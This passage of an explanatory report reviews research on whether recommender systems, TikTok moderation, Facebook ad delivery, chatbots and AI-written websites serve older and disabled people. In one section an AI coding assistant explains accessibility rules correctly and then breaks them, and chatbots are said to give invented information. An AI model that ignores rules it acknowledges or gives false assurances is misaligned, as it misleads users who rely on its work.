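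Even the direction of that difference is unclear. Deldjoo and Nazary write that the model favoured older users, but the figures and labels in their table show that describing people as old made the recommendations worse. A single significant result is also unsurprising, because six independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one. The experiment demonstrates a useful way to test for age stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether language models have them when they recommend films.

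### What older people understand about their feeds

A person who understands a recommender can partly correct it, for instance by avoiding videos that would lead it to recommend more like them. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Falling behind again?*, studied this ability, which they call algorithm literacy, in 21 older adults. It involves being aware that algorithms choose what people see, knowing something about how they choose, and being able to influence them. Almost all the participants were at least somewhat aware of the algorithms.

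*When YouTube Meets Grandma*, Zhang and Liu's summary of this study and an earlier one, describes how they asked people aged 60 to 75 to draw how YouTube picked videos for them. Some drew a system that looks for videos similar to those they had already watched. Others drew one that guesses a person's tastes from details such as age, gender and location. Both are reasonable descriptions of what recommenders can do. Some participants compared YouTube to a free newspaper funded by adverts, or to television commercials chosen for the likely audience.

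Many had also learned to steer their feeds. They clicked on some videos and ignored others to "train the algorithm", and a few watched without logging in or cleared their history to start again. These last two methods deprive collaborative filtering of the records it needs. A person who keeps clearing an unsuitable history leaves the system with about as little data as a very light user does.

These interviews are good evidence against the idea that older people passively accept whatever a feed shows them. They can't show how common such skills are, since 21 people is a small sample and nobody over 75 took part. The studies also didn't measure whether the participants' efforts improved their recommendations. An older person who understands YouTube well may still have to work harder than a younger user to get a good feed.

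### Why there are no comparable figures for disabled users

The datasets that Neophytou and colleagues used record details such as age and gender but not disability, so researchers can't use them to calculate an NDCG for blind listeners or deaf film fans. Disability labels are also scarce elsewhere, which makes it hard to build a substitute.

Recommender systems could serve older and disabled users worse for several reasons. Someone who finds an app tiring to operate may use it less, which gives the recommender less data to learn from. A blind viewer may choose films mainly because they have audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen. Collaborative filtering would give that viewer, like Rosa, good suggestions only if enough other people had made similar choices.

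Viewing time may also be a source of error, because a feed may treat a long pause on a video as interest when the person is still looking for the skip button. The problem Mehrotra and colleagues describe for slow readers could be much larger for people who use a screen reader or a switch device. All of this is plausible, but it is inferred from how the systems work, and a measured gap could be large, small or absent.

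### Does TikTok hide disabled people's videos?

Recommender systems also determine who gets an audience, and there is one clear case of disabled users being excluded. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published TikTok's internal instructions to moderators to limit the reach of videos by people they considered vulnerable to bullying, including people with autism, Down's syndrome or a facial disfigurement. TikTok had not asked the people affected. The company confirmed that it had used such a policy, called it a blunt and temporary response to bullying, and said it had since dropped it.

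In *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 blind TikTok users about how the platform removes or restricts content. Twelve described problems with automatic checks that did not allow for how blind people make videos. One woman said the system flagged her videos as showing an "underage naked person" because her face was often at the top of the frame and she used to wear a strapless dress. A sighted person could have seen the problem on the screen and moved the camera, but TikTok gave her no accessible warning.

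Another woman, who is blind, posted a video about her father's abuse, with captions that quoted him. TikTok banned it for hate speech in "a split second". She posted it again without captions and it stayed up, but a friend with a hearing impairment could then not follow her videos without a written explanation.

Fifteen participants blamed social causes, including harassment by sighted users. They described people who mocked them with questions that broke no rule, then reported them when they replied angrily. The participant whose complaint gave the study its title lost an appeal over one such reply. Others suspected TikTok of shadow banning, or secretly reducing how many people see an account's posts. One participant noticed that her videos got plenty of views when she only used her voice but few when she danced, and concluded that TikTok did not want to show blind people.

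In *I'm Constantly Getting Comments Like, 'Oh, You're Blind.'*, Lyu, Shen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 blind creators who were women or LGBTQ+ and heard related complaints. Participants reported that the system flagged words such as "blind" and "queer", and some changed their clothing to avoid trouble. If ordinary words for an identity can trigger a restriction, people will struggle to describe their lives or find others like them.

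Interviews like these can establish what happened to a video the platform openly removed, but are much less reliable on shadow banning, because a creator sees only the number of views and has to guess the reason. Perhaps viewers scrolled past the dance videos because they preferred the woman's conversation. The researchers also recruited people who were open about their blindness on TikTok and were still active there, so the interviews can't show how many blind users have these problems, or whether sighted creators have them less often.

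### How an audit can produce a false shadow ban

An audit of political videos on TikTok shows how misleading view counts can be. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts for most of April 2026 and recorded their views every hour. The accounts took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. To compare large and small accounts, the researchers measured reach as:

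Reach = 1,000 × views / followers

When all 556,946 hourly observations were pooled, one side appeared to have a much smaller reach than the other, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance seemed to be less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. The difference disappeared when the accounts were compared using a single value for each.

The first analysis mistakenly treated hourly counts from the same accounts as independent, which is like counting hundreds of recordings of eight speakers as hundreds of people. The opposing accounts also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The side that looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

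Ibrahim and Girmay's analysis could rule out moderate or large differences in reach for the accounts they studied, but not small ones. It included too few videos on immigration enforcement to support a conclusion about that topic. Because it compared accounts, it doesn't show whether TikTok demotes particular posts by the same person. It also provides no direct evidence about disability. TikTok has admitted restricting disabled people in the past, which makes disabled users' suspicions more reasonable than a drop in views alone would.

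The method would work well for studying blind creators. Auditors could match their accounts with those of sighted people who have similar audiences and make similar videos, and compare results account by account. To test whether the word "blind" reduces reach, they could ask the same creators to post pairs of videos that differ only in that word. The audit would need many creators as well as many videos.

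### Job adverts that older people never saw

Adverts on social media are personalised too, and companies have openly excluded older people from seeing some of them. In December 2017 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large American employers had used Facebook to show job adverts only to people in certain age ranges. Verizon, for example, aimed a recruitment advert at people aged 25 to 36 with an interest in finance. A qualified 50-year-old would not have known the advert existed, and so would have had no reason to complain.

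Facebook at first defended the practice, but in March 2019 it settled legal cases with civil rights groups and others. It agreed to stop American advertisers from choosing audiences by age, gender or postcode for adverts about jobs, housing and credit. Employers could no longer set a maximum age, which had been the most direct way to exclude older people.

But the employer's settings only determine who can see an advert. Facebook's software then predicts which of those people are most likely to respond and shows them the advert. This second step works like a recommender system and can skew the audience even when the employer wants to reach everyone. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts aimed at the same broad audience and found that Facebook showed the supermarket cashier adverts to an audience that was about 85% female.

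A later audit found that delivery varies by age as well. In 2022 Levi Kaplan and colleagues bought Facebook adverts that differed in the person pictured, using both stock photographs and artificial faces. Adverts picturing older people tended to reach older audiences. An employer who illustrates a vacancy with a 25-year-old may therefore reach fewer older people without intending or knowing it. There were exceptions, such as pictures of young women, which Facebook showed disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

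These audits can show that the software caused the skew, because the researchers controlled the adverts and changed one feature at a time. They don't measure how many older people missed a job as a result, and Facebook may have changed its software since. The charge of neglect applies differently to age limits and skewed delivery, because an employer that sets an upper age limit has decided to exclude people, while the skew is a side effect of predicting clicks. Facebook can easily measure that skew, since it knows the age its users give and who saw each advert.

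### What can re-ranking achieve?

A company can try to correct unequal recommendations without rebuilding its recommender. Li and colleagues tested a method called re-ranking, which takes the system's list of candidates for each user and chooses a shorter final list from it. The software picks the items with the highest total predicted preference, on condition that the quality of recommendations in two groups doesn't differ by more than a set amount:

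Maximise Σ Wᵢⱼ × Sᵢⱼ, subject to |M₁ − M₂| ≤ ε

Sᵢⱼ is how much the system expects user i to like item j, and Wᵢⱼ is 1 if the final list includes that item and 0 if it doesn't. M₁ and M₂ are the average quality scores of the two groups, and ε is the largest gap allowed.

Li and colleagues compared the most active 5% of Amazon customers with everyone else. On grocery data, with a recommender based on a neural network, the NDCG scores (given here as percentages) were:

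| Users | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most active | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Everyone else | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| All users | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Gap between the groups | 32.2 points | 10.9 points |

The method shrank the gap by about two thirds without making most customers worse off, and the overall average rose slightly. But active customers lost 18 points while everyone else gained 3, so about 86% of the narrowing came from making the best-served people worse off. A company would therefore find the 3-point gain easier to defend than the smaller gap.

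This test grouped users by activity, not age. The method might still help older people, who were more often light users in the Last.fm data. A company could also apply it without asking for a date of birth. It would not help an older person who uses a service constantly and has unusual tastes, and it might make that person's recommendations worse.

Correcting each user's recommendations separately avoids that problem. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, most of whom work for Amazon Music, compare how popular a person's recommendations are with how popular their past choices were:

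e = (share of past choices less popular than the median recommendation) − 0.5

If 80% of the music Rosa has played is less popular than the median recommendation, e is 0.3, and her recommendations are too mainstream for her. The method adjusts the recommender's internal calculations to favour less popular items for her. If a user's e is negative, it favours more popular items. Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering films, beer reviews and visits to places in Tokyo, and report that it brought recommendations closer to users' preferences without making them less accurate.

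They also found that popularity bias is not universal. On three of the four datasets, the uncorrected system tended to recommend items that were less popular than users preferred, and methods that pushed everyone away from popular items made the mismatch worse. A company that removed popular items from older people's feeds, assuming they were getting too many, could therefore make their recommendations worse. The researchers did not report results by age or disability.

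Building a separate recommender for each age group is not a reliable answer either. Schedl and Bauer found that tailoring music recommendations to age groups improved them for every group up to 18 but made them worse for adults. Adults of similar age may differ too much in taste for age to be a good guide, though the adult group also covered a much wider age range than the children's groups. Letting people see and edit what the system has concluded about them would not require assuming that age predicts taste. Zhang and Liu recommend simple controls of this kind, which would let older users remove a few bad suggestions without clearing their whole history.

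## Can older and disabled people operate chatbots and AI-built websites?

Blind people can operate the best-known chatbots, but finding, rereading and copying an answer takes them far more steps than it takes sighted people. AI-built websites vary more widely in accessibility. Some models produce pages with no serious faults that a scanner can detect, while others produce pages with dozens of unlabeled links and form fields.

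### Why a chat window is hard for a screen reader

A screen reader reads a page one element at a time, starting from the user's cursor. When a sighted person sends a chatbot a question, they see the answer appear above the message box. A blind person's cursor is still in the box, and the screen reader will not announce new text elsewhere unless the page's code marks that area as a live region. Developers do this with ARIA, a set of W3C attributes that describe a page to assistive software. They can set a live region to "polite", so that new text is read after the current speech finishes, or "assertive", so that it interrupts the current speech.

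Chatbots can be hard to follow with a screen reader because they stream their answers, showing a few words at a time. If a chatbot writes 300 words in six seconds and the screen reader speaks 300 words a minute, nearly all the text arrives while the screen reader is still on the opening lines. If the developer has made the whole conversation a live region, meaning a part of the page whose changes are announced automatically, the user may hear a queue of broken fragments. Without a live region, the user hears nothing and can't tell a slow answer from a failed one.

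A better design announces a short message such as "Generating a response" and adds the answer to the live region only when it is complete, so that the screen reader reads it in one piece. At the AA level, WCAG already requires developers to code status messages so that a screen reader can announce them without moving the user's cursor.

Screen reader users often need to return to an answer to check a number or reread a sentence. Headings make the answer much quicker to find because screen readers have a key that jumps from one heading to the next. Buttons also need names that make sense out of context. In a conversation with 20 answers, a user who moves from button to button hears "Copy" 20 times. A name such as "Copy answer about train times" would identify which answer the button copies.

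The page also has to manage keyboard focus, the place that receives the next keystroke. If a user presses "Stop" and the button disappears, focus may jump to the top of the page, and the user has to move back down through the menus. Moving focus to the message box prevents this. Developers can make all these changes with ordinary web code, without changing the language model.

### A scan of 106 chatbots

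In *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025) tested 106 chatbots for such faults. They gathered 322 from directories, research papers and web searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking", and kept those that still worked in a web browser. Some filled a whole page, and others were small windows inside a larger website. The researchers ran three automated tools on each chatbot, and used a fourth for guided checks by hand where the automated results were unclear.

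More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility problem. Almost 45% of the problems came from missing page structure or misused ARIA attributes, both of which affect screen readers directly. Yet the average accessibility score from Google's Lighthouse tool was 87 out of 100. Lighthouse combines many checks into one number, so a page loses only a few points for a fault that may stop someone from using it. Two of the chatbots, ChainGPT and TaxBot, had such faults, which can include dialog boxes that a screen reader can't enter and a broken Tab key order.

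The scan is better evidence that faults are common than of how much trouble they cause. PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse itself, so the close agreement Rajmohan and colleagues cite between the two tools doesn't independently confirm the results. Where a chatbot sits inside a larger website, some of the faults may be in the surrounding page. A scan of a freshly loaded page also can't detect when a screen reader fails to announce a chatbot's answer.

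### Four chatbots with a screen reader

To find problems of that sort, someone has to hold a conversation. Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity with three blind and two sighted accessibility experts. The experts wrote a question, read the answer and asked for more detail, then moved between answers and copied one into another document. Lighthouse had given all four websites more than 90%, but the experts still met obstacles in each:

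| Chatbot | While it writes | When it finishes | Moving between answers | Copying an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Screen reader reads the answer | Headings, "You said" and "ChatGPT said" | Button doesn't identify the answer |
| Copilot | Silence | Screen reader reads the answer | Headings, "You said" and "Copilot said" | Button doesn't identify the answer |
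| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", but the user must find the answer | Headings containing each question | Button hidden in a "More options" menu |
| Perplexity | "Pending", but only sometimes | User must find the answer | No headings | Button doesn't identify the answer |

No chatbot did best on everything. Gemini had the clearest headings, but users had to hunt for each new answer. ChatGPT read answers aloud, but users had to move past several links and buttons to hear one again. Its file upload button also appeared twice to the screen reader, once with no label. In Perplexity, one expert found answers by repeatedly searching the page for the word "Response".

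Leporini and colleagues judged all four chatbots generally usable, and every control on the main pages worked from a keyboard. But the blind experts had each used screen readers for more than 20 years. For instance, none of the chatbots had its own shortcut to the message box, but the experts knew that pressing E would take them back to it. Someone who lost their sight at 75 and is still learning to use a screen reader would probably struggle more. The researchers did not time the tasks, so the study gives no figure for the extra effort, and the companies may have changed their websites since.

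### Google's own list of faults in Gemini

Large organisations often ask software companies for an accessibility conformance report, a standard form in which the company rates its own product against WCAG. Google (2025) issued one in December for the education version of Gemini, after testing 31 screens by hand, with scanners and with NVDA, a free screen reader.

WCAG 2.2 has 31 criteria at Level A, its most basic level. Google rated Gemini as fully meeting 15 and partly meeting 14, and the other two did not apply. With 14 criteria only partly met, Gemini did not conform even at the lowest level. It also fell short on several AA criteria, including text contrast. The faults affected people with quite different needs:

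| Fault | People it affects most |
|---|---|
| New or changed content may go unnoticed, on about 20 of the 31 screens | Screen reader users |
| Some functions in the header, side menu and new-chat screen don't work from a keyboard | People who can't use a mouse |
| Some buttons have a different name in the code from the one on the screen | People who control a computer by voice |
| Some messages disappear, and the user can't keep them open for longer | Slow readers, blind people and people with cognitive disabilities |
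| Enlarging the page to 200% cuts off text on some screens and removes functions on others | People with low vision |
| Generated videos lack captions | Deaf people |

Leporini and colleagues could reach everything by keyboard, but they examined only Gemini's main page. Google also tested functions such as sharing and document editing, which may explain why its keyboard finding was different.

Some of the ratings look generous. Under the form's definitions, "partially supports" means that some functions fail a criterion, and "does not support" means that most do. Google rated Gemini "partially supports" on the criterion for the names and roles of controls, but wrote that software can't determine these details for "most, if not all" components, so either the rating or the explanation must be wrong. Google also treated one criterion on audio description as irrelevant, saying that Gemini contains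 no prerecorded video, although it had noted elsewhere that Gemini's generated videos lacked a description.

Even so, the document is candid, and more useful to a disabled customer than a general promise of accessibility. It shows that by December 2025 Google knew about these faults and the screens on which each occurred. Many were easy to fix. Giving a button a name takes a few words of code, whereas no company yet knows how to transcribe severely dysarthric speech reliably. If the same faults were still there a year later, Google could hardly blame ignorance or technical difficulty.

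Developers could fix every item on such a list and still leave a chatbot awkward to use. For example, a button labelled "Copy" can pass a check for button names even when the user can't tell which answer it copies. *Accessibility Fairness Practices in AI Applications for People with Disabilities* (Gross, 2026), a master's thesis at San José State University, argues that current rules and development processes don't account for what is distinctive about generative AI. Gross tested ChatGPT and the Gemini features in Gmail against existing technical standards and a new framework written for AI, then checked the framework through tests with users.

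### Blind users report progress

Interviews can show whether such faults matter to people who use chatbots every day. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans about their experience of tools including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. All of them relied on screen readers, and seven used AI tools several times a day.

Participants complained of unlabeled message boxes, unclear buttons and copying that didn't work. One participant could hear an answer through the screen reader JAWS but could not copy it: "I do not know where that answer is." Leporini and colleagues had found the same problem. It matters a good deal at work, where people often need to put an answer into an email or a report.

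Participants also said that accessibility had improved significantly over time, which made them more willing to treat the remaining barriers as temporary. This is good evidence that companies have not simply ignored blind customers, since the participants had no reason to flatter them. But Dey and colleagues chose participants partly for how much they used AI. Anyone who had given up on chatbots after failing to find the message box would not have been in the study, so it probably understates the barriers.

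Their main suggestion about the interface is that a chatbot should announce when it is still working and when it has failed. Otherwise, a blind person, who can't see that an answer has stalled halfway, may mistake it for a complete one.

### What the tests leave out about older people

None of these studies recruited participants by age. The largest age groups in the interviews were people in their thirties and forties, and the experts who tested the four chatbots were chosen for their skill with screen readers, which most older people don't use. An older person with several mild impairments will have other difficulties.

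Possible barriers in Google's report include pale text, messages that vanish and functions that disappear when the page is enlarged, all of which would affect people whose eyesight and reading speed have declined. Gemini's message box said "Enter a prompt here", and Leporini and colleagues thought that less experienced users might not know what a prompt was. Long answers may push the question off the screen, so the reader has to remember it.

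On the other hand, a chat window could suit many older people better than an ordinary website. It has one box to type in and accepts everyday language, so there are fewer menus to learn. In the study by Viranda and colleagues, 80 older adults held spoken sessions with an AI assistant at home and rated it favourably for ease of use, although its designers had adapted it to them.

Researchers could run a usability test to find out which effect is stronger. They would ask older people with ordinary, mild impairments to find the message box, ask a follow-up question, enlarge the text and reopen yesterday's conversation, and count how many finished each task without help. Conformance reports and tests with expert screen reader users can't measure this.

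### How accessible is the code that AI writes?

People also meet AI through the websites it builds. A developer, or someone with no training at all, describes a page in a sentence or two and the model writes the code. AIMAC, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation, which promotes digital accessibility, measures how accessible the result is when nobody asks for accessibility. Each model writes 28 pages, one for each of 28 kinds of website, such as sports or science. A scanner called axe-core then counts the faults, and a formula turns each type of fault on a page into a score:

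Score = base weight × (1 + k × log₂ N)

N is the number of times the fault occurs. The base weight is 5 for a critical fault, such as a button with no name, and 2 for a serious one, such as low contrast. The factor k keeps one mistake repeated many times from dominating the score. It is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.5 for most serious ones and 0.33 for contrast. A page's "debt" is the sum of its scores, and a model's overall result is the median debt over its 28 pages, where zero is the best possible result.

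In January 2026 the benchmark ranked 37 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest debt, at 2.77, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest, at 10.65. The Gemini model left 47 links and 29 form controls without names. Google distributes axe-core as part of Lighthouse, so it already had a tool that could find these faults.

Paying more did not reliably buy better code. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 3.05 and cost $1.94 for all 28 pages, compared with $95.45 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 4.47, while its much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.06 and produced 810 faults, about twice the average. AIMAC's explanation is that models that get better at visual design may trade accessibility for looks. Companies release new models every few months, however, so the order changes quickly. Results for two kinds of page from a later run show how much the debt can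 vary:

| Model | Gaming page | Science page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM 5 | 4.90 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.56 | 5.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.12 | 3.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14.46 | 13.53 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did four times worse on AIMAC's gaming page than on its science page, so a single page is a poor measure of a model. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, scored zero on both, meaning the scanner detected no critical or serious faults. Since all these models learned largely from the same web, companies' training choices must make a large difference. Learning from an inaccessible web, which critics often blame for models' inaccessible code, therefore can't fully explain a score of 14.

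A page with zero debt may still be unusable for a disabled person, because axe-core can't test whether the keyboard order makes sense or whether a screen reader user could complete a purchase. The formula also suits some users better than others. A page with 50 pale labels scores 2 × (1 + 0.33 × log₂ 50), or about 5.7, and a page with one nameless button scores 5. That weighting is sensible for a blind user, since the button may block the whole task and the pale text makes no difference, but the page with 50 pale labels is much worse for an older person with weak contrast vision. Low contrast accounts for 83% of faults in the January run, so the formula gives less weight to the kind of fault that AI produces most and that older people are especially likely to notice.

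The benchmark's website also compares AI pages with real ones. The AI gaming pages averaged 16 faults, and real gaming websites averaged 56.9. The comparison is unreliable, as AIMAC partly acknowledges, because different scanners produced the two figures. Real home pages also carry adverts, tracking software and years of old code, which newly written pages don't. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the idea that AI code is always worse than what people write.

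### Does it help to ask for accessible code?

In October 2026 AudioEye, which sells accessibility software, published a test of whether AI tools build accessible websites when asked to. It asked five tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable, to build a news site, an online shop and a financial services site that met WCAG. The company concluded that the tools did not meet basic accessibility standards.

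This is a vendor's study, and its conclusion helps the vendor sell. Six months earlier, Barton (2026), AudioEye's head of communications, had already told the company's customers in *Why LLMs Can't Make Your Site Accessible* that AI-assisted development was making the web less accessible. A competitor, accessiBe, commissioned audits of two shops built with Lovable in June 2026 and also sells a remedy for the faults such audits find. The findings could still be correct. But nearly all websites fail WCAG, including those written by people, so failures in AI-built sites do not show that AI tools do worse than a typical developer.

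Steenhout (2026), an independent specialist, describes similar trouble in *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?*, after several months of giving an AI coding assistant explicit accessibility rules. The assistant correctly explained why the rules mattered, then broke them. When it was asked to turn a document into a web page, it replaced the headings and lists with generic containers, which removed the structure that screen reader users rely on. Some tasks took eight or nine rounds of correction.

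Steenhout openly opposes generative AI and reports one person's experience, so his account can't show how often this happens. But it is specific, and it describes a risk that the benchmark can't measure. Steenhout noticed the missing headings because he is an expert, while a shop owner who asked for an accessible site and was assured that it was accessible would have no reason to check.

### Did AI coding make the web less accessible in 2026?

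Every year WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites. In 2025 it found at least one WCAG failure on 94.8% of them (WebAIM, 2025). The most common failures were low-contrast text, on 79% of pages, and images without text alternatives, on 56%. In 2026 the share of failing pages rose to 95.9%, and many specialists blamed AI. Gullo (2026) writes in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It’s Fixing It* that the rise wiped out six years of slow progress.

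The figures don't support that description. Matthias Ott, who lists WebAIM's results for each year, gives 98.1% for 2020 and 95.9% for 2024. The 2026 result therefore undid one year of progress and left the rest in place. The other measurements also look less dramatic over three years than over two:

| Scan | Home pages that fail | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
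| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

An element is any piece of a page, such as a button, an image or a block of text. Pages had about 14% more elements in 2026 than in 2025. (Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives the one-year increase as 22.5%, but that is the increase since 2024.) At the 2025 rate of errors per element, pages in 2026 would have averaged 58 errors, slightly more than the 56.1 that WebAIM reports, so growth in page size is enough to account for the whole rise in errors per page.

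Users could still have been worse off, because a blind person meets 56 barriers on a page even if the error density is only 3.9%. WebAIM warns against judging sites by error density, since developers can lower it by adding elements that do nothing. AI coding tools may also be one reason that pages grew, because they make it easy to produce a lot of code.

The timing is also ambiguous. Developers were already using AI coding tools in 2024, and errors fell by 10% over the following year, but errors rose in 2025, when developers used the tools more heavily. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that WebAIM ran the latest scan in February 2026, so the results don't cover anything newer models have written since. The scan also covers only popular home pages, which are unlikely to include a shop that someone built with AI last month.

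To separate cause from coincidence, researchers would need to know which websites were built with AI. HTTP Archive, which studies how websites are built, says there is no reliable way to tell yet. Until there is, researchers' best options are to follow projects whose developers record their AI use, or to give AI tools to some developers but not others and compare the pages they make.

AI could also increase the number of barriers even if its code is no worse than people's. Groves (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Development*, asks whether a team that doubles its output has doubled its capacity to check for accessibility. Suppose a team releases ten features a month and checks them all, then starts using AI and releases 20 but still checks only ten. If people and AI both make a mistake in one feature out of five, and the checks catch every mistake, the team goes from releasing no faulty features to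 two a month. Groves adds that coding agents copy existing parts of an application, so one faulty menu can end up on every screen.

This argument is more convincing than the claim that AI inherently writes bad code, since some models do well in AIMAC. It also fits the experience of Eggert, an accessibility specialist who reviews dozens of projects a year. In *Band-aid accessibility*, Eggert reports rarely having seen quality as low as in 2026 and suspects that most software is now released untested, with problems well beyond accessibility. AI coding has probably contributed to the rise, but the scan can't measure by how much, and the case against AI coding rests mainly on plausible mechanisms and professional opinion.

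### Repairing a website with one line of code

Some companies offer overlays, which are scripts meant to remove the barriers without changing the website itself. The site's owner adds the script with a single line of code. When someone opens the page, the script runs in their browser, looks for faults and tries to correct them, for example by using image recognition to describe an image that has no text alternative. Most overlays also add a menu for changing the contrast or text size.

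An overlay can repair only the problems it detects, and scanners miss many accessibility problems. Correcting a problem is also harder than detecting it. A script can detect that a button has no name, but it has to infer from an icon whether the button saves or deletes a document, and a wrong name may do more harm than no name.

The best-known overlay company is accessiBe, which advertised that its AI could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving customers. The commission said the product had failed to fix basic parts of some websites, such as menus, headings and tables, and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The commission's order, which became final that April, bars accessiBe from claiming without evidence that its automated products make websites compliant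 or keep them compliant.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on how well the product worked. The order doesn't ban overlays, and a menu that enlarges text may help an older visitor who doesn't know that browsers can do the same. The deception harmed website owners, who paid for compliance they didn't get, and disabled visitors, who still faced barriers that the owners believed they had removed. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) describes the main danger of AI as this kind of substitution, where a company buys a tool and stops doing the ordinary work of accessibility.

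Buyers can ask for better evidence than an advertisement, such as results from the kind of test described in *Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026). The researchers built two websites containing a range of WCAG violations, added three AI-powered overlays in turn, and checked the results with software and by hand. Because they had planted the violations themselves, they knew what each overlay should fix, which nobody knows for certain about a live website.

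Eggert describes screen reader users who, instead of waiting for companies or overlays to fix software, use AI coding tools to add accessible features to it or build their own versions. They have an advantage over overlays, which apply automated guesses to every visitor, because they know what they need and can test the result at once. Eggert supports people who do this, but worries that one person may not be able to maintain an app for years, and that developers may do less for accessibility if they expect disabled users to patch the software themselves.

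## Do AI assistants answer older and disabled users as well as others?

A person who can operate a chatbot may still get worse answers from it than other people do. But many disabled people gain more from AI than anyone else, because it can describe pictures aloud and turn speech into text. This weakens the simple claim that AI products neglect disabled users, though people can depend heavily on a product that serves them badly.

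### What disabled people use AI for

In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of the disabled participants used AI to describe images, compared with 26% of the others. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a later analysis of the same survey, reports that 79% of blind and low-vision participants did. About half of these users did so every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Nearly all the blind and low-vision users used it to read text, and three quarters used it to find out things like what was in a can.

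Among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 61% used AI captions, mostly for recorded videos and video meetings. Blind people did more with voice assistants than sighted people did. For example, 82% of blind users dictated messages with an assistant, compared with 54% of sighted users, according to the foundation's *Select Uses and Benefits of AI*.

AI assistants save some disabled people a lot of time. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, who has cerebral palsy and limited use of her hands. Making a table in Microsoft Word takes her about 45 minutes through the menus, but ChatGPT does it from one spoken instruction. Sophie, who has dyslexia, types a letter the way she would say it and has ChatGPT make it formal. A disabled student in the foundation's survey valued a tutor that "doesn't get impatient with me" when they needed an assignment broken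 into small steps. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how much a typical user gains.

Disabled and non-disabled people gave similar answers about how AI affected their work. Overall, 56% of those who used AI in their jobs said it made the work easier, and 44% said it made the work harder.

### Why some people don't use it

The survey included only AI users, so it can't show how many older or disabled people use AI at all. Among those users, 43% of the oldest group used AI for notes and writing, compared with 71% of Generation Z, but most people of every age used voice assistants. Many older people have retired and have fewer notes and reports to write, so the difference in writing isn't necessarily due to a barrier.

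In the American Foundation for the Blind's full survey report, 10% of disabled participants said they had faced an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of participants without disabilities. The usual problems were inaccessible videos, training that was hard to understand, and lessons that required a mouse. These figures probably understate the problem, because the survey included only AI users and so left out anyone whom such a barrier had kept from using AI at all. Chatbots also exclude people when their controls don't work with a screen reader.

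Other people choose not to use AI for certain tasks. When sharing private information, such as an account number, 73% of participants preferred a human support agent to a chatbot, whether or not they were disabled. Dey and colleagues found that blind users asked AI for the small, frequent help they used to ask of relatives, but still preferred a person's help with money, medicine and finding their way.

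Users make that choice freely, but a company can influence it by designing the options. Hanuschock and Silverman asked people who used image descriptions whether they would rather have AI or a person read them something sensitive. If the AI neither saved nor shared the image, 60% preferred it. If it shared the image with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users did. Many people who refuse to show a chatbot their bank statement would therefore probably agree to if the software ran entirely on their phone.

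### Answers that assume the user can see

Blind people often ask chatbots how to do things on a computer. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who regularly did this. Participants complained of instructions such as "click the green button", which are useless to someone who can't see the screen and works from a keyboard. They also described rambling answers, broken links to tutorials and invented information.

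Chatbots that give blind users mouse-based instructions probably learned to do so from help pages written for sighted people. Kodandaram and colleagues point out that Microsoft's own instructions for inserting a table in Word rely on screenshots and mouse clicks, without giving the equivalent keyboard steps. The interviews don't show how often chatbots do this, or whether some do it more than others.

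The models can often do better when asked. Chris, a blind man interviewed by the Digital Accessibility Centre, asks ChatGPT for instructions "from a blindness perspective". With that prompt, it gave him an omelette recipe that relied on touch, sound and smell, and described the inside of a toilet cistern by shape and texture. ChatGPT can give such instructions, but Chris has to know he can ask for them and remember to do so.

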